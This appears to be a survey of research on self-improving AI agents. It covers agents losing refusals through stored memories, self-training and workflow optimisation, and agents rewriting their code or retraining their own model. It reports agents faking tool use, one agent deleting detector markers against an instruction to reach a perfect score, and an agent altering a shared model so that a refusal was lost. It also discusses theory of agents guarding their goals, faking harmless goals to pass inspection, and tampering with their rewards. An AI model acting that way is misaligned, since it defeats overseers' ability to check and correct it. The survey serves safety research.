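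Agents can also adopt other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 test samples, and asked six models to package these as tools. Qwen3 235B refused most often, at 7.28 percent of the time, while GPT-4o refused 0.27 percent of the time. However, the researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to consult the code only for reference. When they asked Qwen3 235B to assess safety first, it refused 69 percent of the samples.

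For self-training, the researchers examined Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks, solves them and learns from the results, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models tested. The researchers also gave two of the models the malicious-code requests, and refusal rates fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent in one and from 32.5 to 5 percent in the other. When the researchers repeated the training themselves and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

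SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, trains on tasks of increasing difficulty that it generates from its own failures. After this training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3 percent of tests, up from 39.5 percent. With phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because SEAgent also became much better at ordinary computer tasks, and an agent that is bad at those tends to fail at harmful tasks too. But it had also stopped refusing some requests. For example, it began editing a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers, while the original agent refused this kind of harmful instruction.

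The workflow test used AFlow, an automatic optimiser, to reorganise how Qwen2.5 72B solved programming exercises. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three solutions independently and then choose among them. Accuracy on a validation set rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. But on the malicious-code requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Shao and colleagues found that, when choosing among solutions, the model could favour a more detailed one even when it was more harmful.

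A rough calculation shows how this could happen without the agent learning anything about malware. If each of three independent attempts ended in a refusal 36.3 percent of the time, all three would do so with probability

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

A final step that always selected code over a refusal would therefore leave about 5 percent of requests refused, close to the measured rate. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a person could have designed the same three-attempt workflow, and testing a hand-designed version would show whether the automatic search mattered.

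### Attempts to restore safety

Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, and they added a safety instruction to the step that chooses among solutions. They gave one self-trained model further training on 1,000 pairs of answers selected for safety.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
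|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with misleading histories: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Self-trained 7B model: safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Optimised workflow: refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

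Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level. The memory instruction did not measurably reduce the coding agent's performance, as it still solved 60 percent of the 50 programming problems. The workflow fix depended on someone first noticing which step was causing harm, and the next round of optimisation may produce a different structure. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a vulnerability scan before saving and another safety check at each reuse, but they did not test either.

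### Unsafe behaviour from harmless lessons

Zhao and colleagues studied stored experience in more detail. They kept the weights of their seven models fixed, and in the main experiments every lesson came from a harmless task. Web agents practised on realistic shopping sites, forums and other websites, while household agents practised 269 chores in a simulator. The researchers then tested the agents on separate sets of harmful tasks.

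With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for every model on every test. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the seven models, it rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, about 3 to 12 in the household simulator and 2 to 7 on another test of web agents.

A longer prompt might distract a model from its safety rules, whatever the extra text says. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions to keep the prompt the same length. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART for agents that used ReasoningBank.

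| Model | No lessons | Stored lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone evidently had little effect. However, the extra instructions preserved the safety requirements and added clarifications and constraints, which might themselves have kept attack success down. Neutral text of the same length, such as an encyclopedia entry, would have been a useful further control.

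Three annotators examined cases in which adding the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some lessons contained steps that are harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a kitchen. Others taught general procedures, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, which the agent then followed when it should have refused. These two explanations covered 95 percent of cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART.

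In the remaining cases, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a task it had previously failed. This was rare on BrowserART, but in the household simulator it accounted for 26.5 percent of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Part of the rise in attack success in the simulator therefore came from greater competence rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

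Retrieving more lessons made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. When agents kept learning during use, attack success rose early and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, the attack success rate for Qwen3 32B on the web test rose slightly, from about 52 to over 55 percent, and the increase did not reverse.

One possible remedy is to let the agent learn from refusals as well. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the practice material and controlled which outcomes the agent stored. When it stored only successful completions of harmful tasks, attack success rose further. Storing refusals, with or without completions, kept attack success down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. This over-refusal suggests that the agent had learned a general reluctance to act and could not reliably tell which new tasks it should refuse.

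### Forgetting old skills

New lessons can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as an increase in an agent's errors on old tasks after an update chosen to reduce its errors on new ones. The update can be to any changeable part of the agent, such as its weights or skill library.

Their mathematical account applies most directly to weights. Suppose the weights are at a point where small changes cannot reduce L_old. The agent now takes a step of size η against the gradient g of the new loss. The old loss then rises by approximately

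(η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H describes how sharply L_old curves in each direction. Consider a model with two weights, a and b, whose old loss is 5a² and does not depend on b. Starting from zero, moving b by 0.1 costs nothing on the old tasks, while moving a by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the old loss. Whether learning causes forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the update as well as its size. For notes and program code, which have no gradient, the formula is only an analogy.

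The proposed remedy is to choose the update that minimises

L_new(R) + λΩ(R, R_old),

where Ω penalises changes to whatever supported the old skills and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ protects more but leaves less room to learn. For weights, Yu and colleagues use an established technique that estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. For skill libraries, they merge similar entries and protect those with a record of usefulness. For memory, they protect notes that have repeatedly proved reliable, and for workflows, they remind the optimiser of the goals and safeguards that made the original version work.

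The workflow experiment produced the largest differences. Yu and colleagues started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and let an optimiser revise it for complex ones. With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the unprotected workflow then averaged 41.8 percent on the simple tasks and 23.9 percent on the complex ones, compared with 52.8 and 33.4 percent for the protected workflow. The unprotected version had accumulated so many validation steps that it sometimes rejected valid actions only because they were unusual. But the test was small. On the simple airline tasks, the difference between 57.1 and 64.3 percent was one task out of 14.

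These workflow scores compare two methods after the change, so they do not measure how much either version forgot. Yu and colleagues do give before-and-after figures for memory, which show modest forgetting. After the agent added notes on new topics, its average accuracy on old mathematics topics fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent without protection and to 83.3 percent with it. In the skill-library and self-training experiments, protection improved final scores by at most 2.6 percentage points.

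An agent can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests when it is trained on other tasks. A developer could include refusal tests among the old tasks that the penalty protects, but Yu and colleagues measured only task performance. Their method could also preserve dangerous skills, since it protects skills that were useful in the past whether or not they are safe.

### Do dangerous tools accumulate?

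Lin and colleagues argue that tool libraries work like a ratchet. An agent keeps tools that help it finish tasks, and evolution almost never favours giving up an ability, so a useful but dangerous tool stays and later versions of the agent inherit it. There is pressure to drop safety checks, however, because they take time and sometimes block a task. An agent scored only on speed and completion may keep a file-sharing tool and discard the tool that checks permissions.

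Harmless tools can also become dangerous in combination. For example, a tool that reads files and another that sends email can together leak private documents. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs with ten tools to 780 with 40. Nobody can test every longer sequence of tools in a large library.

Lin and colleagues support the ratchet mainly by argument. They point out that two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, have no mechanism for expiring stored skills. They also cite Shao and colleagues for the claim that agents create and reuse vulnerable tools in over 76 percent of cases, but that was the rate for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models. The rate at which unsafe tools enter a library also does not determine how long they stay.

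An agent that stores its skills in a library can lose abilities as well as gain them. The library in Yu and colleagues' experiment has a fixed capacity, and when it is full, the unprotected version deletes the entries the agent uses least, which causes the agent to forget those skills.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because deleting tools by how often they are used ignores danger. Suppose a full library contains a tool that creates public links to documents, which the agent uses 40 times a month, and one that checks whether a document is confidential, which it uses twice. The next deletion is more likely to remove the check. Shao and colleagues constructed a case where losing the check would matter, in which an agent first shares a promotional poster through a public link and then receives a request to share a draft financial report with the company's board.

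To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to follow a tool library through many rounds of additions and deletions. They could label the tools with an independent security scanner, then compare how long secure and insecure tools stay in the library when the agent uses them equally often. If usefulness alone protects a tool from deletion, the two groups should last equally long, and frequently used insecure tools should outlast rarely used secure ones.

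The outcome would still depend on the rule for removing tools, which a developer can change. For example, the developer could give each tool an expiry date or require a new scan after a certain number of uses. Deleting a flawed tool may not undo all the damage, since the agent may have copied the flaw into other tools. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well developers can repair those copies, or on whether a problem stays fixed once the agent resumes learning.

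### Is self-revision itself the cause?

Models can become less safe without any self-revision. Shao and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' safety training. For a related comparison, Shao's team collected correct solutions to coding tasks that one of the Absolute Zero models had generated for itself, then used conventional fine-tuning to train the original model to reproduce them. The tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

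Before any training, 70.5 percent of the model's responses on HarmBench were safe. Self-training reduced this to 63.5 percent, and conventional fine-tuning to 52.25 percent. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, so strong pressure to perform a task can overwrite it. Their comparison covers only one small model, and both versions learned from problems that the model had set itself. Training a third version on problems chosen by people would show whether the choice of problems also matters.

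Zhao and colleagues did not compare an agent's own lessons with similar ones written by a person, but other results suggest that stored lessons can affect an agent even if it did not write them. Researchers supplied the misleading refund and medical histories. In another small test by Shao and colleagues, agents received plans written by GPT-4.1 and then faced 30 tasks with deliberately broken tools. Qwen3-Coder, a different model, invented results in 73.3 percent of the tasks with the plans and 63.3 percent without them, a difference of only three tasks.

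Small changes in set-up can also affect refusal rates. Before any revision, Qwen2.5 72B refused 36.3 percent of the malicious-code requests in the workflow experiment and 46.3 percent of the same requests in a memory experiment. After the agent accumulated memories, its refusal rate in the memory experiment fell to 11.9 percent, a much larger difference than the gap between set-ups. A control that replaced the agent's lessons with an ordinary programming manual would still be valuable. If the manual lowered refusals just as much, any text that encourages the model to get on with the task might have the same effect.

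On current evidence, the content of the lessons and training pressure explain more of the decline than self-revision itself. Self-revision affects how these influences reach the agent. A company that fine-tunes a model can inspect the data, add examples of refusals and test the result before release. An agent that saves a lesson after every task skips those steps unless someone builds them into its approval gate.

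## Agents that rewrite their own code or replace their own model

A stored lesson works only if the model reads and follows it, whereas an edit to the scaffold takes effect every time the code runs. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes code the more powerful thing for an agent to edit. For example, if the scaffold delivers messages to the wrong conversation, a note in memory can't fix the problem, because the model doesn't choose where messages go. Bad edits take effect just as reliably. A model may ignore a careless note, but once an agent deletes a safety check from its code, the check is missing from every later run.

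### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real coding agent, where even an extra testing tool may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system begins with a single agent, made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It then repeats four steps:

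1. **Pick a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents and draws one at random. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Propose an edit.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and names one feature to add to itself.
3. **Make the edit.** The parent receives its proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
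4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the strongest agents get the longest tests. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

A new agent does not have to beat its parent to be kept. Its score only affects how likely it is to become a parent later. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent's chance were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solved 50 percent of the tasks and had four offspring would then have half the chance of an agent that solved 20 percent and had none. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep weaker agents because they can lead to strong ones. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

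The approval gate is therefore very permissive. It checks that an agent still works, and the benchmark then steers the search towards agents that solve more tasks.

The agents cannot retrain the model, alter the benchmark, or change how the archive works or how the system selects parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this to future work because of cost and complexity. The newsletter alphasignalai, in *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*, attributes the system's difficulty with tasks other than coding to its partly fixed improvement process. Hyperagents, the Meta system described earlier, builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and makes more of that process editable.

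The main runs lasted 80 rounds each and used two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of repair tasks in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
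| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of the useful edits would look familiar to a software engineer. Later agents could view files by line and replace a chosen piece of text, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best.

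The second and third rows show why the choice of evaluation tasks matters. The gain was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain probably came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. The rest is more likely to be real, since the evolved agents also did better with other models and on a benchmark that was new to them.

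Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed to modify themselves. In one comparison, the original agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This supports the idea behind the design, which is that editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. In another comparison, the system had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one poor edit held back every later version.

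### A higher score from a changed measurement

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different objective, which was to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes did this when its context got very long. It would write that it had run the tests and that all of them had passed, although it had run nothing.

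To detect faked tool use, the researchers had the scaffold insert markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated earlier tool use tended to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the tool use was fake. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score of up to 2, based on whether it avoided faking tool use and whether it really used tools in every call. The agents could not see the code that checked for markers while they modified themselves.

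After 150 rounds, the run had produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing claims of tool use from the output when no tool had run. The other reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, by removing the markers from the record despite an instruction to leave them alone. This did not solve the problem, because the model, with no markers to copy, could go on faking tool use without setting off the detector.

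The edit looked harmless. It replaced three markers with one tidier record of the tool's name, input and result, which a code comment described as using a structured format. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might have approved it as routine cleanup. The researchers treat the log of code changes as a safeguard, and it did let them find the cause, but only because they knew what to look for.

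Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They report that agents did this more often when they could read the checking code. Hiding that code reduced the problem but did not solve it, because the measurement depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. In the payments example, the developer could keep all 200 test tasks out of the agent's reach and still be misled if the tests relied on log entries that the agent could rewrite.

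The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated, all of which ran in isolated environments with time limits. The marker case fits that finding because the edit did no damage outside the experiment. But the system ranked the false solution above the real one, and versions descended from it would have inherited a scaffold in which the detector no longer worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the agent cannot modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

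### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built a similar system that chooses the agent for each edit more greedily. In every round, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, identifies an improvement and implements it. Weaker versions stay in the archive as a record but aren't chosen to make edits.

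"Best" in this system means more than solving the most tasks. The utility function for each task is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

where cost and time count only up to their limits. If the agent runs out of time, the system halves the result. One percentage point of score is worth 0.005, the same as saving 20 cents or six seconds per task. A safety check that took 12 seconds would therefore have to raise the score by two percentage points to pay for itself. If the check only prevented harm that the benchmarks did not measure, removing it would count as an improvement.

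Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 percent to 51 percent. It reached 47 percent in round nine, fell to 27 percent in round 13 and peaked at 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily shift a score by seven points, so the difference between the last two versions means little, but the overall rise is too large to be luck.

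The gains also depended on the kind of task, and the agent improved very little on difficult mathematics and science questions. The starting system averaged 76 percent on the two sets of questions, while o3-mini, one of the models inside it, scored 87 and 79 percent by itself. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that already reasoned well. Better code can help by giving a model tools it lacks, such as a precise file editor, but it helps less when the model can already solve the problem by itself.

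The system also contained an overseer, a language model that by default checked the agent every 30 seconds for loops or departures from its task. It could send the agent a message or stop it. However, the agent was free to improve the code that included the oversight mechanisms, and two of the benchmarks were defined in the same codebase. Such an overseer can keep an agent from wasting time, but it cannot guarantee much about an agent that is allowed to rewrite the overseer.

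### Rewriting an agent that people already use

Both systems started with small research agents and clear benchmark scores. MOSS, which Cai and colleagues released in May 2026, rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, a large open-source agent that people use through chat services and other channels. No single benchmark covers everything such an agent does, so MOSS starts from the agent's failures. It regularly scans recent conversations for poor responses, and users can report others. Each round of editing aims to fix one batch of these responses.

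An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits the code. It finds the likely source of the failures and plans a repair. After the plan is reviewed, it writes the code, which is also reviewed. MOSS then starts temporary copies of the new version, without access to users' saved data, and has them retry the failed tasks. A further stage rates four to seven key points for each task, using criteria fixed before the editing began.

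If the result is good enough, MOSS asks the user for permission to install it. The user can read the plans, code changes and scores before deciding. MOSS then replaces the running version and restores the old one if the new one fails a basic health check. In a test with four tasks, one cycle raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61.

Cai and colleagues contrast this directed approach with earlier systems, which they say try random mutations and keep those that score well. That description is incomplete for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents read their own failure logs before proposing an edit. The more important difference is that, in the directed approach, a person approves the result before it reaches users.

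That person can learn only a limited amount from the test. Four tasks are very few, and rerunning the failures that prompted an edit can show that the edit fixed them, but not that everything else still works. The health check shows only that the new version is running properly. MOSS normally labels a batch "converged" when the failures are fixed, but it can also do so when several rounds have brought no further improvement, so a user who sees only that label could approve a version that still fails.

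MOSS is also a borderline case of *self*-modification. The agent that talks to users can start the process and report on it, but another agent writes the code and a fixed program controls the order of the stages. MOSS modifies itself if the system is defined to include all of these, but it is closer to automated maintenance if the system is only that first agent. The narrower definition makes oversight easier because the process that judges an edit can be separate from what the edit changes.

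### An agent that replaced its own model

In all three systems, people asked for the modifications. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 experiment by the AI security company Irregular, examined what happens when no one asks. Irregular built a system around a single open-weights model, one whose weights users can download and run themselves. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights, as they might in a company that runs one capable model for many purposes.

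The application translated plain-language requests into queries in kelp, a language Irregular had invented. It initially got none of the test requests right. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could edit the application, but it also had access to the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model.

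The coding agent traced the wrong outputs to the model it shared with the application, trained that model further and put the new version into service. This changed the application, as intended, but it also changed the model that would power future copies of the agent. The agent need not have wanted to change itself to do this, since it was repairing a component that gave wrong answers.

Whether agents proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on their capabilities and surroundings. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. A company could therefore lower the risk by removing those tools or by giving its agents a good alternative. But capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it.

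Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it, so counting proposals would overestimate how many models agents replace. Developers still should not rely on agents failing at this, because the obstacle is engineering skill, which more capable agents will probably have more of.

Irregular then examined what such an update could do beyond fixing the queries. In one demonstration, the new model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Earlier experiments had found that models also lost refusals through memory and self-training, but this change affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

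If the payments company ran its systems this way and its agent trained the shared model on logs that contained customers' names, deleting the logs afterwards would not remove the names from the weights. An unrelated service, such as a chatbot for job applicants, might reveal them. The company could restore the old model if it had kept a copy, but first it would have to discover that the model had changed, and there would be no edit in the chatbot's own code.

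Changes that future copies inherit raise an older problem in computer security. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed that malicious code hidden in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, can insert itself into every later version of the compiler. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus applies this to coding agents that can rebuild themselves from a written specification, and argues that the specification is what people need to review because an agent can regenerate the code at any time. Irregular's result shows a limit to that approach. If the model doing the rebuilding has stopped refusing something it used to refuse, rebuilding from a clean specification will replace the code but leave the model altered.

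The experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can be enough to lead an agent to replace the model, if the agent has the necessary access. It does not measure how often this happens in practice. Irregular gave the agent everything it needed to replace the model, and a made-up language is an unusually strong reason to consider training. Many companies also use models through an outside provider and have no access to the weights.

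### Modification as a purpose and as a means

These cases differ in why the agent made the change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and MOSS, modification was the assigned task. It was also the assigned task in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which models edit their weights directly and try to repair damaged copies of themselves. In Irregular's experiment, the agent chose modification as a way to do a different task.

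When modification is intended, people expect the system to change and can prepare by keeping earlier versions, logging the edits, isolating the system and deciding how to judge each result. These preparations may be inadequate, as the missing markers show, but someone is at least examining the modified agent. The main safety question is whether the tests measure the right things.

When an agent modifies a model as a means to completing another task, there may be no such tests. The person who asked for correct queries will check the queries. If they are correct, the task will appear complete, and nobody will notice the lost refusal because nobody had a reason to test for it. In effect, the new model is approved on the basis of a test that was designed only to check the task.

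The payments example shows how the same edit can fall on either side. The agent removed a pause in which the developer reviewed each change. If the developer had asked the agent to make itself faster, they would probably have examined its code and noticed that the pause was missing. If they had asked it to repair the library, they would have examined the library instead and might not have noticed.

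An agent that modifies itself to achieve a goal is not necessarily disobeying instructions. In the experiments by Cao, Zeng and colleagues on unauthorised steps, agents exceeded the permissions the task had defined. Irregular's agent, by contrast, had an open-ended goal and access to the tools, and training a model is a standard way to improve its answers. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Teaching agents to follow instructions more faithfully would not help much in this case, because the instructions did not settle whether the agent could change the model.

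The marker case combines both kinds. The researchers had asked the agent to modify itself, but it removed the markers to get a higher score, against an explicit instruction. Asking an agent to modify itself therefore mainly makes people more likely to find edits that don't serve the intended purpose, and does not ensure that every edit will serve it.

### What the gains do not show

Published results do not show that an agent that improves its own ability to make improvements will progress faster and faster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues, concludes that existing studies have not established unrestricted self-improvement or improvement that reliably accelerates.

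Self-improvement accelerates only if later rounds bring larger gains than earlier ones for the same effort. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 21 percentage points in the first four rounds, but by only 15 in the next eleven. Percentage points are an imperfect measure of improvement because the remaining tasks may be harder, but these scores show no sign of acceleration.

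The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer than the version with a fixed editor, which is some evidence that better editors make better edits. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent matched human-designed open-source agents but fell short of the best proprietary ones. Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their final scores are weak evidence of what current agents could reach and do not rule out faster improvement with stronger models.

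Hao Wu and colleagues identify the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent validation as the central constraints. The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the importance of feedback and validation. An agent that had disabled a detector received a perfect score because the feedback was poor, and a gain of 24 points fell to 16.5 in testing on the full Polyglot benchmark. More computing power would let such a system try more edits, but would also give it more chances to find edits that exploit a flawed test.

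The scaffold experiments also leave the model unchanged, which limits how far they can go. Irregular's agent did change its model, but it did so to answer queries in one invented language. That gives no reason to expect the new model to be better at making the next modification. To show that the process can sustain itself, an agent would have to retrain its own model, show on independent tests that the new model is better at making such changes, and repeat this over several generations.

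## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its goals

An agent that rebuilt itself over many generations might end up with goals its first version didn't have. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would try to prevent this by protecting their goals from modification. If he is right, both good and bad goals could survive any number of rewrites.

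### Why an agent would guard its goal

An agent that picks actions by their expected results would evaluate edits to itself the same way. Its later versions will pursue whatever goal an edit leaves in place. If that goal differs from the present one, they will do less for the present goal and may work against it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. Judged by the agent's original goal, this edit does harm for the rest of its future. A faster algorithm would bring benefits for just as long, so the agent has reason to improve its abilities but leave its goal alone.

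Omohundro describes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The argument does not assume that the agent values its own existence or has feelings. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), these drives follow from the assumption that a system pursues some goal rationally.

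An agent would sometimes have reason to change its goals. In his talk, Omohundro mentions an agent whose utility function refers to its own stored value, and another that deletes rarely used parts of its goal to save storage. In a more realistic case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might deter a rival by giving itself a desire to retaliate even at its own expense and showing the rival this new goal, which would make its threats credible.

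An agent may also give up part of a goal under pressure. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that preserves some of its goals than be completely destroyed, and a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Both systems still act on their present goals, because they give up part of what they want in order to save the rest. An agent whose programmers can read its goals might likewise adopt a harmless goal to pass inspection, after arranging for something to switch it back later.

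### Agents that can alter their own code

Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) examined self-modification in variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and introduced a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but accepting turns it into an agent that can only repeat a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little and can no longer act to recover.

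A companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by Ring and Orseau, adds a "delusion box", which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can use the box to set the reward permanently to the maximum of 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If r is the reward it expects without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when its confidence exceeds

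1/(2 − r).

For an agent that expects 0.6, this is about 71 percent.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a simpleton that always receives zero reward. With the box set to give a reward of 1, the agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its original code survives. Its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world.

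The reward-seeking agent protects its code and its formal goal, as Omohundro predicted, but it stops doing the task its designers had in mind. In his talk, Omohundro proposes defining goals by what should happen in the world, such as winning chess games, rather than by a number in a register that counts wins. But an agent learns about the world only through its inputs, and Ring and Orseau show that even an agent with a specific goal will use the box if the goal refers only to observations.

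### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for conditions under which it fails. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function u(t) gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later scores count for less.

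They define three agents by how they calculate the value Q of an action:

hedonistic: Q = E[u(t+1) + γV(π)]

ignorant: Q = E[u(t) + γV(π)]

realistic: Q = E[u(t) + γV(π(t+1))].

Here E is the average over what the agent might observe next, and V is the value of everything after that, calculated by the same rule. The agent's current policy is π, and π(t+1) is the policy it will actually have after the edit. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents keep using their current one, but the ignorant agent assumes it will behave as before, whereas the realistic agent accounts for how the edit will change its behaviour.

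Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects to score 0.6 on average if it plays properly, but 0 by its original utility function if it makes the switch, because it would then have no reason to play well.

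| Agent | Goal used to score the future | Behaviour it expects after the switch | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future goal | Makes no difference | 0.6 | 1 | Switches |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Same as now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | The present goal | No effort at chess | 0.6 | 0 | Declines |

These are values per step. With γ = 0.9, the total over an endless future is ten times as large, so the hedonistic agent compares 6 with 10 and the realistic agent compares 6 with 0.

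After switching goals, the hedonistic agent only has to prevent anyone from restoring its old one. In the worst case, its only goal becomes survival, although Everitt and colleagues say it might also be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent does not try to modify itself, but it may damage itself by accident. A Mars rover of this type could drive into a rock and break its computer because it assumes in its forecasts that the computer will always work.

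The same distinction applies to approval gates. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to replace the script that tests its new versions, and it compares two scripts by the pass rate each would report. It will choose the easier script, just as the hedonistic agent chooses the constant goal. To avoid this, the agent would have to predict how its later versions would behave under each script and judge that behaviour by the current standard.

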